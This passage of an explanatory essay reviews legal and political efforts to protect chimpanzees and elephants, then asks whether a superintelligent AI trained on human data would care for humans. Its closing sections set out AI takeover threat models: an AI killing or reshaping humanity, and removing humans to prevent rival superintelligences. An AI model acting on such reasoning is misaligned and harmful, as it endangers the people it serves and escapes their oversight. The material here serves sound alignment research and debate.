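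Protecting chimpanzees also moved some of the harm to monkeys. Under the 2011 criteria, researchers must first consider alternatives that include monkeys, and the companies that developed the two new hepatitis C drugs had tested them on macaques, dogs, rabbits, rats and mice. The number of monkeys affected was probably small compared with the tens of thousands that laboratories were already using. Still, one would expect this result from Francione's objection, since a rule based on closeness to humans protected the closest animals and left the next closest as substitutes.

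More recent changes in the use of monkeys have followed the availability of other methods. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibody drugs and some other drugs, and to use methods such as computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue instead. It expected safer drugs and lower costs as well as fewer animal experiments. In December it proposed letting companies shorten or skip some long safety studies on monkeys. Antibody drugs were also among the first areas where the 2011 committee found chimpanzees largely unnecessary. Late in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, told its scientists to wind down their monkey research, which involved about 200 macaques.

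The CHIMP Act entitles chimpanzees to a sanctuary when researchers have finished with them, but no federal law does the same for monkeys. After NIH's announcement in November 2026, *NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary* (Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, 2026) urged federal leaders to give monkeys the same chance.

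## Legal rights for apes in courts, parliaments and referendums

The CHIMP Act provides a sanctuary only for chimpanzees that the US government owned or supported for research. It does not cover chimpanzees kept in roadside zoos or by private owners. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American campaign group run by lawyers, has tried to free such animals by asking courts to recognize them as legal persons, meaning beings or organizations that can hold rights. It has not yet won a case, although lawyers in Argentina have won rulings for two apes.

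The NhRP now makes nearly the same argument for elephants, which are more distantly related to humans than dogs are, as it does for chimpanzees. If kinship influences judges, the chimpanzee cases should do better than the elephant cases.

### How a habeas corpus claim works

Habeas corpus is a court procedure for testing whether someone's confinement is lawful. Ackerman (2025) sets out Michigan's rules for it in the appeal ruling *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. Anyone can apply on a prisoner's behalf, and a "prisoner" can be a patient in a mental hospital or a child in a custody dispute. The judge then orders whoever holds the prisoner to justify the confinement, unless the application shows that the prisoner is not entitled to relief. If the confinement is unlawful, the judge orders the prisoner's release, and can place someone who needs care in another person's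 custody.

Only a "person" can benefit from a writ of habeas corpus, so a judge who decides that a chimpanzee is not a person can reject the application without hearing evidence about the animal's mind or living conditions. Most of the American cases have ended this way.

A legal person need not be human. Corporations are legal persons, so they can own property and sue. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Rights Group to Michigan's Highest Court* (2025) defines a legal person as an entity with at least one legal right. The group asks for one right, to bodily liberty. Opponents can answer that corporations are a poor precedent because they exist to serve human purposes, whereas an animal would hold rights for its own sake.

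Fahey (2026), a retired New York judge, recalls in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* that the lawyers' first petitions challenged the chimpanzees' confinement as unlawful whatever the conditions. The lawyers could have complained of cruelty, which every state has a law against, but they did not claim that anyone had abused the chimpanzees or ask for better cages. A judge who pitied a chimpanzee could therefore help it only by ruling that it was a person.

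### Four chimpanzees in New York

In December 2013 the NhRP filed petitions for four chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo were at Stony Brook University, where researchers studied their movement to learn how humans came to walk upright. Primatologists supplied statements about the similarities between chimpanzees and humans in brain development, communication, autonomy and sentience.

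The trial judges refused all the petitions. In December 2014 an appeals court in Albany rejected Tommy's case because, it reasoned, rights go with duties. It held that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" or be held legally accountable for what they do. A month later another appeals court rejected Kiko's case because his lawyers wanted to move him to a sanctuary, not set him free, and the judges thought habeas corpus could not be used merely to change the place of confinement.

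The case of the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo got further. In April 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe ordered Stony Brook to appear in court and justify holding them. In July she ruled that the Albany decision bound her, but she called efforts to win rights for chimpanzees "understandable" and thought they might succeed someday. The university then returned the pair to their owner, the New Iberia Research Center. In 2018 New Iberia, which was retiring its colony, sent them to a sanctuary in Georgia without a court order.

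The NhRP filed new petitions for Tommy and Kiko, and in 2017 an appeals court in Manhattan rejected those too. The lawyers had pointed out that infants and people in comas have rights without being able to bear duties. The judges replied that these "are still human beings, members of the human community." That answer abandons the duties test, because it bases rights on species rather than on the capacity for duties.

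### Four accounts of what a person is

In February 2018, 17 philosophers submitted a brief to New York's highest court in support of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. They identified four accounts of personhood in the earlier rulings and argued that none of them could justify excluding chimpanzees while including every human.

The species account, which defines a person as a member of *Homo sapiens*, is the closest to kinship because biologists define species largely by descent. The philosophers objected that species change gradually and have no essence that every member shares, and that drawing the line at species rather than genus or family is arbitrary. Dawkins used his chain of mothers to make much the same point.

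On the social contract account, persons are those who accept duties to society in return for its protection. The philosophers answered that in the classic theories, people are already persons with rights when they make the contract, which only makes them citizens. Taken literally, the account would also deny personhood to infants and many adults with severe cognitive disabilities.

Such people do count as persons under the community account, which defines persons as members of a web of social relationships. But then Tommy and Kiko should count too, since humans took them from their own kind and made them depend on human society. The philosophers' argument does not need to mention ancestry. The same reasoning would cover a pet dog, but not a wild chimpanzee that has never met a human.

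Under the capacities account, personhood depends on abilities such as autonomy, self-awareness, emotion and reasoning. No single ability is necessary, so the account can include humans who lack some of them. The philosophers thought chimpanzees have enough of them to qualify.

In Impact Ethics' *Confronting a manifest injustice* (2018), one of the philosophers summarized their claim that the courts "have not offered an adequate conception of personhood." This is a more modest claim than that chimpanzees are persons. A judge could consistently hold that all humans are persons and no animals are. The philosophers object that nothing justifies this distinction, but judges often apply distinctions that they did not create and would not defend as philosophy.

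### Judge Fahey's opinion

In May 2018 the court declined to hear the case. The Hastings Center's *Might Chimpanzees Have Legal Rights?* notes that the court accepts only about 5 percent of appeals, so the refusal was not surprising. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal, mainly because these were repeat petitions, but he wrote separately to say that the court had not decided whether the chimpanzees' claim was right.

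In that opinion, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Fahey (2018) rejected the argument from duties because a parent can seek habeas corpus for a baby, and a son or daughter can seek it for a parent with dementia. He also thought the Manhattan judges had relied only on the fact that chimpanzees are not human. He would have asked whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty instead of whether it fits a definition of "person," and he thought the answer depended on what chimpanzees are like. The unrebutted evidence was that they remember the past, plan ahead, recognize themselves in mirrors, make tools and show signs of grief when a companion dies.

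Fahey raised ancestry near the end of his opinion, writing that chimpanzees and humans "exist on a continuum of living beings" and share at least 96 percent of their DNA. He used this to argue against sorting every being into persons and things, and in the next sentence he returned to chimpanzees' autonomy and intelligence.

Fahey concluded that a chimpanzee may not be a "person" but is certainly "not merely a thing." The philosopher in Impact Ethics considered this bolder than the brief's position, because it allows a being to have a right to liberty without being a person. But American law has no such category, so a judge who agreed with Fahey would still have to decide whether the writ applied to such a being.

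### Seven chimpanzees in Michigan

Tommy never reached a sanctuary. He went from New York to the DeYoung Family Zoo, a private roadside zoo in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where the Nonhuman Rights Project says he died alone in a building. In 2023 the group filed a habeas petition for the zoo's seven remaining chimpanzees. The group alleged that they had too little company and spent the whole winter indoors. It also alleged that one of them, Louie, had lived alone for at least half his life and that the zoo had used him on a leash as a prop for visitors' photographs.

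The trial court refused in December 2023 without a hearing, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld that decision on October 17, 2025. Judge Matthew Ackerman's opinion began with a provision of the state constitution that keeps judge-made English common law in force until someone changes it. To determine who counted as a person under that law, the judges turned to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whose *Commentaries* American courts have long treated as a guide to it.

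Blackstone recognized natural persons, who are human, and artificial ones such as corporations. He put animals under property, which he defined as a man's "sole and despotic dominion" over external things, and traced this dominion to Genesis, where God gives man rule over every living thing. The judges also cited two Michigan cases. The state's Supreme Court described everyone's natural right to take wild animals for food in 1888, and held in 1893 that a dog is its owner's property.

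The NhRP had compared its case to earlier ones in which enslaved people and women sought the writ. According to Ackerman, the comparison weakens the group's case, because the atrocity of slavery was that it treated persons as property. Those who ended it recognized that enslaved people had always been persons, and did not extend personhood beyond humans. The judges also saw "no natural stopping point" to an exception for intelligent animals, and quoted the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked.

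The judges thought only the state Supreme Court could update the common law, but they also gave a reason why it should not. Habeas corpus began as the king's right to know why someone was holding one of his subjects. The judges reasoned that in a democracy the people take the king's place, and that animals are not part of the people. They quoted Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that a covenant with beasts is impossible because they do not understand our speech. On this view, chimpanzees, unlike humans, cannot give up some of their natural liberty and agree to obey laws.

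This argument explains why chimpanzees are not citizens better than it explains why they cannot be granted habeas corpus. Foreigners are not members of the American political community either, yet they can seek habeas corpus when the United States detains them on territory it controls, as Fahey had pointed out in 2018. Infants are members without having agreed to anything.

On July 17, 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, saying only that it was not persuaded that it should. In dissent, Justice Elizabeth Welch (2026) doubted that Blackstone's eighteenth-century reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She noted that "despotic" was Blackstone's word and does not appear in Genesis 1, and that many theologians understand dominion as care. The federal government had once used the idea of dominion to justify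 conquering Native American nations. She also thought the two old cases settled only how people come to own animals, since neither involved habeas corpus.

Welch relied on a brief by three philosophers, including Peter Singer, to counter the social contract argument. They argued that no classical theorist had made basic rights depend on the ability to bear duties, and that Locke and Rousseau thought governments exist to protect rights people already have. She added the familiar objection that humans who are too young or too ill to take on obligations still have rights.

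Welch's positive case rested on evidence about chimpanzees' minds. She retold a story about Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical facility whom researchers had taught some American Sign Language. A visiting researcher asked for his name, and Bruno signed "KEY OUT." When the man signed that he couldn't, Bruno walked to the back of his cage. One observer's reading of a few signs is not strong evidence of what an ape understands about captivity, but Welch also had statements from several experts, including Jane Goodall, and nobody seems to have disputed them. She did not say that the chimpanzees were persons, but she would have heard the case to find out whether scientific knowledge about them should change the law.

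Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) reported that the NhRP argued chimpanzees are "so closely related to humans that they deserve protections." The judges describe a different argument, about autonomy and cognitive complexity. Kinship may be the easiest explanation for a reporter to think of, or for readers to accept, even when the lawyers rely on something else.

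In August the group asked the court to reconsider. Its earlier publicity had cited a poll in which 61 percent of Michigan residents supported recognizing chimpanzees as legal persons. But the group had commissioned the poll itself, and the question included a reminder that corporations are legal persons, which probably made the idea seem less radical.

### Two wins in Argentina and a failure in Austria

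Sandra, an orangutan born in a German zoo, had lived at the Buenos Aires Zoo since the 1990s. In December 2014 a federal criminal court sent a habeas petition on her behalf to the city's courts, remarking in a single sentence that animals hold rights. The court had decided only who should handle the case, but newspapers around the world reported that she had won her freedom.

The more important decision came in a separate civil action in October 2015, when Judge Elena Liberatori declared Sandra a subject of rights and ordered the city to give her suitable conditions, with advice from experts. She relied partly on Argentina's 1954 animal cruelty law, which refers to animals as victims. She reasoned that if an animal can be the victim of a crime, the law already protects it for its own sake. That argument depends on Sandra's ability to suffer, so it would also apply to a horse. Sandra stayed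 in Buenos Aires while the city closed the zoo and looked for a place to send her, and she moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

Cecilia, a chimpanzee at the zoo in Mendoza, was alone after her two companions died. On November 3, 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus on her behalf, called her a nonhuman legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Sorocaba, Brazil. Cecilia arrived there in April 2017, the first ape to leave a zoo because a court had granted the writ. Mauricio said that she was recognizing Cecilia's right to live in surroundings proper to her species, not giving her human rights. She also cited the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

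Mauricio called Cecilia a person, but the ruling resembled a strong welfare order. It met little resistance because the parties had agreed to transfer Cecilia to Sorocaba. In the American cases, owners and zoos fought the petitions, and the judges had to consider how a ruling against them would affect other owners. Argentine trial rulings do not bind other courts the way a decision by a U.S. state's highest court does, so Mauricio could help Cecilia without deciding the status of every animal in the country.

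In an earlier case, campaigners in Austria asked a court to appoint a legal guardian for a chimpanzee named Hiasl, instead of using habeas corpus. Dealers had taken him from Sierra Leone in 1982, when he was young, for use in a laboratory. Customs officers seized him, and he grew up in an animal shelter near Vienna. When the shelter ran into financial trouble in 2007, campaigners feared he would be sold abroad. A guardian could accept donations for his upkeep and protect his interests. The campaigners cited chimpanzees' genetic closeness to humans as well as their mental abilities.

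The judge refused to appoint a guardian, and did so without deciding whether Hiasl was a person. Under Austrian law an adult could have a guardian only if he was mentally impaired or in urgent need of one, and she found that Hiasl was neither. Higher courts held that the campaigners had no standing to appeal, and Austria's Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2008. Hiasl stayed at the shelter. Because the courts could easily avoid the argument from kinship, the case shows little about how an Austrian judge would have weighed it.

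### Elephants as a test of kinship

The last common ancestor of humans and elephants lived roughly 100 million years ago, somewhat earlier than the last common ancestor of humans and dogs. But elephants, like apes, have large brains, long lives and close family ties. The Nonhuman Rights Project's argument should therefore work about as well for elephants as for chimpanzees if judges respond to mental capacities, and less well for elephants if they respond to kinship.

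The group's best-known client was Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had recognized herself in a mirror in a 2005 experiment. New York's highest court, which had declined to hear Tommy's and Kiko's cases, heard hers in 2022 and rejected it by five votes to two. The majority again relied on the argument about duties, and also worried about what a ruling for Happy would mean for pets, farming and medical research. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented at length. When Wilson cited past habeas cases for enslaved people and for abused women and children, the majority called this "an odious comparison with concerning implications."

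According to press reports quoted by the Nonhuman Rights Project, Happy died in May 2026, and the zoo was considering moving Patty, its last elephant, to a sanctuary in Tennessee.

The Colorado Supreme Court considered whether five elephants could sue to leave a zoo in Colorado Springs. ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?* reports that Justice Melissa Hart asked at the hearing, "How do I know when it stops?" and wondered whether people's cats and dogs would be next. In January 2025 the court ruled unanimously for the zoo, holding that an elephant is not a person and so could not bring the claim. According to SBS, Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the decision did not depend on the court's regard for "these majestic animals."

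On October 5, 2026, a Pennsylvania appeals court dismissed a petition for five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. In a brief opinion in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) wrote that "[c]hattels [movable property] have no right to the Great Writ" and adopted the trial judge's opinion as the court's own. The trial judge, Mary McGinley, had consulted a state law that defines "person" to include partnerships, trusts and natural persons, and dictionaries that define a natural person as a human being. She called elephants "extraordinary nonhumans" but left any change in the law to the legislature.

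In the latest case, a Hawaii appeals court ruled in January 2026 against Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. Hiraoka (2026), in *Summary Disposition Order*, held that the plain meaning of "person" does not include animals. He cited, among other things, a 1980 decision about a dolphin, and relied on the Michigan ruling about chimpanzees. In a separate opinion, two colleagues did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but thought the NhRP should take its case to the legislature.

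Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard arguments on November 9, 2026, but has not yet ruled. Patricia Sendao, a lawyer for the city, called the request "a sweeping pronouncement" that would change the state's animal welfare law (blooloop, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*, 2026). A win might be binding only in Mari and Vaigai's case (Civil Beat, *Should Animals Have Human Rights?*, 2026), though the NhRP's lawyer Jake Davis expects it to influence other courts.

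| State's highest court | Animals | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2018 | Two chimpanzees | Declined to hear the case |
| New York, 2022 | One elephant | Heard it and ruled for the zoo, 5–2 |
| Colorado, 2025 | Five elephants | Heard it and ruled for the zoo unanimously |
| Michigan, 2026 | Seven chimpanzees | Declined to hear the case, one justice dissenting |
| Hawaii, 2026 | Two elephants | Heard it; decision pending |

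There is no sign that kinship with humans gave chimpanzees an advantage in these courts. They have done no better than elephants, and only the elephants got a full hearing. That difference is weak evidence that judges prefer elephants, because high courts in Connecticut and California refused elephant cases, Happy's lawyers could build on Fahey's opinion, and each state has its own rules about which appeals to take.

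Judges have applied reasoning from chimpanzee cases to elephants. In its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), the Nonhuman Rights Project complains that the Pittsburgh elephants' opponents, like the Hawaii appeals court, had used the Michigan chimpanzee ruling against elephants. Those who favor the animals also use chimpanzee opinions to support their case. In his brief for Mari and Vaigai, Fahey argues that the principles behind his chimpanzee opinion "apply with equal force" to elephants, because elephants too are autonomous. He could not have extended that opinion's reasoning to elephants if the 96 percent of shared DNA had been essential to it.

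### Resolutions in Spain and a vote in Basel

Legislators can protect apes without deciding whether they fit an existing legal definition, and some have singled out great apes in a way that judges have not. In February 2007, the parliament of Spain's Balearic Islands approved a resolution supporting the Great Ape Project's aims. The resolution was a statement of support and created no enforceable rights, although some accounts call it the first law to give apes legal personhood.

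In June 2008 a committee of Spain's national parliament asked the government to endorse the same project and to ban harmful experiments on great apes and their use in circuses, advertisements and films. Zoos could have kept their apes, though many would have had to improve their enclosures. This resolution was not binding either, and the government did not turn it into law.

Fifteen years later, Spain's parliament went further with its 2023 animal welfare law, which required the government to present a great ape bill within three months of the law taking effect, meaning by the end of that year. The ministry responsible held a public consultation in the summer of 2024, but more than a year after the deadline it had still not sent parliament a bill. A likely reason for the delay is that no party loses many votes by putting the bill off. Cost is a less likely reason, because few apes live in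 Spain and EU law already bans nearly all experiments on them.

In the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, the group Sentience Politics collected signatures for a popular vote on amending the cantonal constitution to give nonhuman primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity. The cantonal parliament tried to stop the vote, but Switzerland's highest court allowed it in 2020. The court pointed out that the new rights would bind only public bodies. Basel's zoo and its large drug companies are private, and the canton kept no primates.

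Voters would therefore have given up almost nothing immediately by approving the rights, but about 75 percent voted no on February 13, 2022. Opponents said that Swiss law already protected animals well and that rights belonged to humans. The zoo also feared that a right to life would prevent vets from putting down a suffering primate. Some voters probably expected the rights to extend later to private companies, which employ many people in Basel. The proposal covered every primate from gorillas to mouse lemurs, so the result does not show how people would have voted on great apes alone.

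Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want rights for their relatives when asked. Americans in Caviola and Allen's survey thought harming a chimpanzee was nearly as bad as harming a human. The samples come from different countries, but the two results are compatible, because a person can think it very wrong to hurt a monkey without seeing any need to give it a constitutional right.

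### Who may own an ape in the United States

No federal law forbids private individuals from keeping chimpanzees. About half the states ban keeping primates as pets, and the rest require a permit or have few rules. Since captive chimpanzees were listed as endangered in 2015, an owner has generally needed a federal permit to sell one across state lines, but not to keep one.

The Captive Primate Safety Act, which members of Congress first introduced in 2005, would end most of the trade in primates as pets. In February 2009 a pet chimpanzee named Travis mauled and blinded Charla Nash in Stamford, Connecticut. The House passed the bill eight days later, 323 to 95, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsors were still reintroducing it in 2025.

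As the bill's title indicates, its supporters have argued mainly from public safety, along with the animals' welfare. Kinship counts as a risk in the safety argument, because primates can catch many human diseases and pass them on. In December 2022 Congress banned private owners from keeping lions, tigers and other big cats as pets. It had heard much the same safety and welfare arguments about primates, but it acted first for big cats, which are more distantly related to humans. The popular 2020 television series *Tiger King*, about tiger owners, had drawn attention to the cats.

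### What moved judges and voters

The judges who ruled against the animals relied on the word "person," on duties and on the status of animals as property. These grounds apply equally to chimpanzees and elephants, and none of the judges said that chimpanzees were too distantly related to humans. The duties test does not depend on ancestry, since an extraterrestrial that obeyed the law would pass it. Descent became important only when judges had to explain why human infants count. They then used it to include humans and exclude apes, whereas Clark wanted kinship to extend moral concern to apes.

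The most sympathetic judges, Fahey, Welch, Wilson and Rivera, all took the evidence about animal minds as a reason to reconsider the law, and between them they wrote about both species. But the evidence has not persuaded a majority on any American high court to do so. The judges who rejected the claims often accepted the evidence and praised the animals, but ruled that the evidence made no difference.

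Arguments about welfare helped individual animals the most. Liberatori and Mauricio were concerned about what captivity was doing to Sandra and Cecilia, and each animal had a sanctuary to go to and an owner that was willing or preparing to give it up. Hercules and Leo lost in court but went to a sanctuary after their owner decided to retire its chimpanzees. The House of Representatives acted in 2009 out of concern for public safety. In Basel, arguments about kinship, minds and welfare did not persuade most voters to create a right.

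These stated reasons may not be the whole explanation. A judge who feels that apes are family might prefer to write about cognition, which is easier to defend. Kinship may also have had an effect before the cases began. The NhRP's first clients were chimpanzees, and there was an unusually large body of research on their memory, planning and self-awareness. Scientists had done that research partly because chimpanzees are our relatives, so ancestry may have helped supply the evidence even though the lawyers did not rest their case on it.

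## Would an AI trained on human data treat humans as relatives?

So far, humans have been the more powerful relatives and have decided what happens to apes. If AI systems become much more capable than people, humans could end up in the apes' position. Some people hope that such an AI would care about humans because it came from them.

Humans' treatment of apes gives little support to the hope that an AI trained on human data would treat humans as relatives. People have known for 150 years that they are related to apes, and have mostly treated them according to what else they wanted. But an AI would be related to humans in a different way than humans are related to apes, and some of the differences are in our favor.

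### What a language model inherits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in billions of passages of text, mostly written by humans. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. To predict well, the model has to pick up patterns in what people know and value. Developers then train it further by strengthening the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls the results "acquired preferences," as opposed to the drives that natural selection built into animals.

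Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, but chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved. AI developers choose a model's training text and which answers to reward, so they have a chance to make the model treat people well.

A model also inherits attitudes that people have expressed, but not the genes that helped produce them. People express more concern for apes than they act on, so a model that learned mainly from what they say might behave better than they do. But human writing also describes hunting, experiments and palm oil plantations, often without disapproval, and training a model to predict text does not specify which attitudes it should adopt.

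The comparison with apes also assumes that a smarter AI would dominate humans as humans dominate apes. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that this generalizes from a single example. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them. Several readers replied that humans gained their advantage by accumulating knowledge over generations, not by being much cleverer as individuals. A somewhat cleverer AI might therefore have no comparable advantage. But AI systems might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, because an AI can copy itself in minutes, while training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years.

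### The hope that AI will identify with us

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 LessWrong post by someone who works with advanced AI, makes the hopeful argument in roughly these steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with access to enough human knowledge will see humans as its precursors and identify with them, as humans identify somewhat with chimpanzees. Memories that it shares with people will strengthen the bond.
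2. Intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves.
3. An AI that identifies with humans will therefore preserve humans too.

The author does not expect an AI trained on human data to treat humans as relatives without careful design. When a reader pointed out that chimpanzees have few rights, the author cited Jane Goodall and suggested that most people neglect chimpanzees because human attention is limited. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could care about many more things. This is reasonable, since a person who devotes her life to chimpanzees cannot also devote it to hungry children, but an AI running in many copies could attend to both.

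Other readers doubted that the problem for apes is a lack of human attention. One wrote that people care more about other things and would happily trade away chimpanzees' well-being, numbers and freedom to get them. Another doubted that Goodall's concern came from unusual intelligence, since top mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists.

The inference from identifying with humans to preserving them is also weak. Humans identify with other humans and still fight wars. An AI that saw humans as its precursors might also see itself as the next stage, much as people who pictured evolution as a ladder put themselves above the apes. It could then value humanity as its past without caring much what happens to people alive now.

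Humans share 98 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees, and one reader asked what percentage of a superintelligence's training data would come from humans. Nobody knows, because future systems may learn largely from text that other AI systems wrote. Even if the percentage were high, we could infer little from it about how the superintelligence would treat humans, just as we can't infer how people treat chimpanzees from the DNA they share.

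### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would treat people as its babies (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This would reverse the family relationship by making AI the parent. Hinton said the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby."

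Hinton does not expect AI to develop maternal instincts just because humans made it, so developers would have to build them in. But in an interview with Hejuan Zhao (2025), he argued that an AI with these instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct, knowing that it would harm the child. This seems right, since someone who cares about a child will judge a proposal to stop caring by what it would do to the child. However, the argument applies only once the AI already cares about people in the right way.

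Human mothers' care evolved through kin selection, and it favors their own children over other people's. An AI mother would have to care for billions of people whose interests often conflict, and human mothers do not show how to achieve that.

Human children also grow up and start making their own decisions, which people could never do under the care of a superintelligence. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that one of Hinton's slides in 2026 said the AI should want humans to realize "their full but rather limited potential." *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the related worry that a caregiving AI could spoil people and make them passive. Hinton called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far."

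When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tries the idea in a small simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water, and a neural network can either bring it or earn a reward by doing its own task. Balogh proved that if the network's objective and inputs leave out what happens to the thirsty people, it learns exactly the same behavior whatever counts as harm to them. Concern for them therefore has to come from outside that objective.

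Balogh gave a network a fixed definition of harm, a second "mother" network that taught it to judge its actions by that definition, and a veto on harmful actions. Networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the veto blocks harmful actions however large the reward for them, so it is more like a constraint than an instinct. Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep the mechanism, which is the part of Hinton's argument that most needs testing.

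### Why human children care for their parents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that AI will care about humans as its parents. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but that the young care for their parents in only a few species.

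One explanation attributes human concern for parents to particular conditions. Human ancestors had long childhoods and lived in large groups. Older children helped raise their siblings, and old people passed on knowledge and looked after grandchildren. Someone who kept a parent alive was therefore indirectly helping siblings or children who carried many of the same genes. None of these conditions is likely to apply to an AI.

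This shows that an AI would not come to care for its makers the way human children came to care for their parents. It does not rule out an AI learning such care from human writing, which contains many accounts of dutiful and grateful children. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data make an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much." An AI can know what people mean by love without aiming at it. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they add that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk.

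Kindness consists largely of what one does, so the comparison with drunkenness is a weaker objection than it seems. A nurse who perfectly imitated a kind colleague would treat her patients just as well as the colleague does. It is harder to know whether an AI would continue the imitation in situations unlike those that people have written about from experience, such as having the power to do without the rest of humanity, which nobody has ever had.

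Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a distorted form of care could be very bad for us. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, but people mostly came to care about things that were only associated with reproducing. An AI trained to love its makers might likewise end up with something that only resembles love. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation modestly comfortable. The US government has done much the same to its research chimpanzees. It ended their breeding and sent the survivors to a sanctuary, and most people regard the sanctuary as kind.

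### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), argued in an online exchange with Soares that humans might survive even if an AI cared about them only slightly. He said that humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, and that they spend some of their resources on what weaker creatures want. An AI that controlled most of the resources in reach might have to give up a billionth of them to leave humanity alone. Christiano thought it unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would lack even that much kindness, especially since developers train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind.

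One might object that humans also like art, and that this is no reason to expect an AI to like it. Christiano answered that we would ask about art only because we happen to like it, whereas any species that built an AI would want to know whether it would be kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

Soares doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano had in mind. He thought that people who could easily help a weaker species would be tempted to reshape it according to their own ideas of a good life. He added that an AI might grant wishes that people would later regret, like a parent who gives a foolish teenager anything he asks for. Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they found that a creature hated their help, and that this would be enough to avoid killing it.

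Soares moved a little toward the view that an AI might keep people around and alter them instead of killing them. Christiano agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. They still disagreed about whether many kinds of minds would develop considerate kindness or very few would.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few kinds of care for humans would be good for people. An AI that cared slightly about people getting what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Its other preferences could also interfere with its care. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want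 to change them.

The treatment of apes gives each side some evidence. People care enough about apes to pay for sanctuaries and national parks, but apes are still in steep decline because people also want land and meat. For Christiano to be right, an AI would have to give up a much smaller share of its resources to spare humans than people would to spare apes. That could be true of an AI that can use the rest of the solar system. Soares has replied elsewhere that an AI with no concern for humans would use the Earth's resources as well. He also thinks it would have a reason to get rid of humans that people never had with apes, since humans might build a competing superintelligence.

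### From kin selection to Lo and Zhao's rule

Kin selection cannot directly make an AI care about people, because an AI shares no genes with them. But people decide which AI systems to run and copy, and their choices could favor systems that care about people. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when Butler would be right. In the model, an AI can spend all its resources on making more copies of itself, or give up a fraction c of them to help humans. Humans then reward some of the AIs with extra resources, B, measured on the same scale. A helpful AI receives the reward with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. On average, the helpful AI therefore gets (2s − 1)B more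 than the selfish one. With r standing for 2s − 1, competition favors AIs that always help if people do better than chance at picking them out and

rB ≥ c

This looks like Hamilton's rule, except that r measures how well people can tell helpful systems from selfish ones. Suppose helping uses 10 percent of an AI's resources. If people judge 90 percent of systems correctly (s = 0.9), the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of the AI's resources to make up for the loss. If they judge 60 percent correctly (s = 0.6), it must be at least 50 percent. If people reward systems at random, no reward is large enough.

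An AI in this model is like a hunting dog that gains from an exchange, not like a relative. Even without such rewards, competition can favor some helpfulness if people are more likely to restore helpful systems after a failure. But this incentive weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, it disappears once the systems can do so about a fifth as well as humans.

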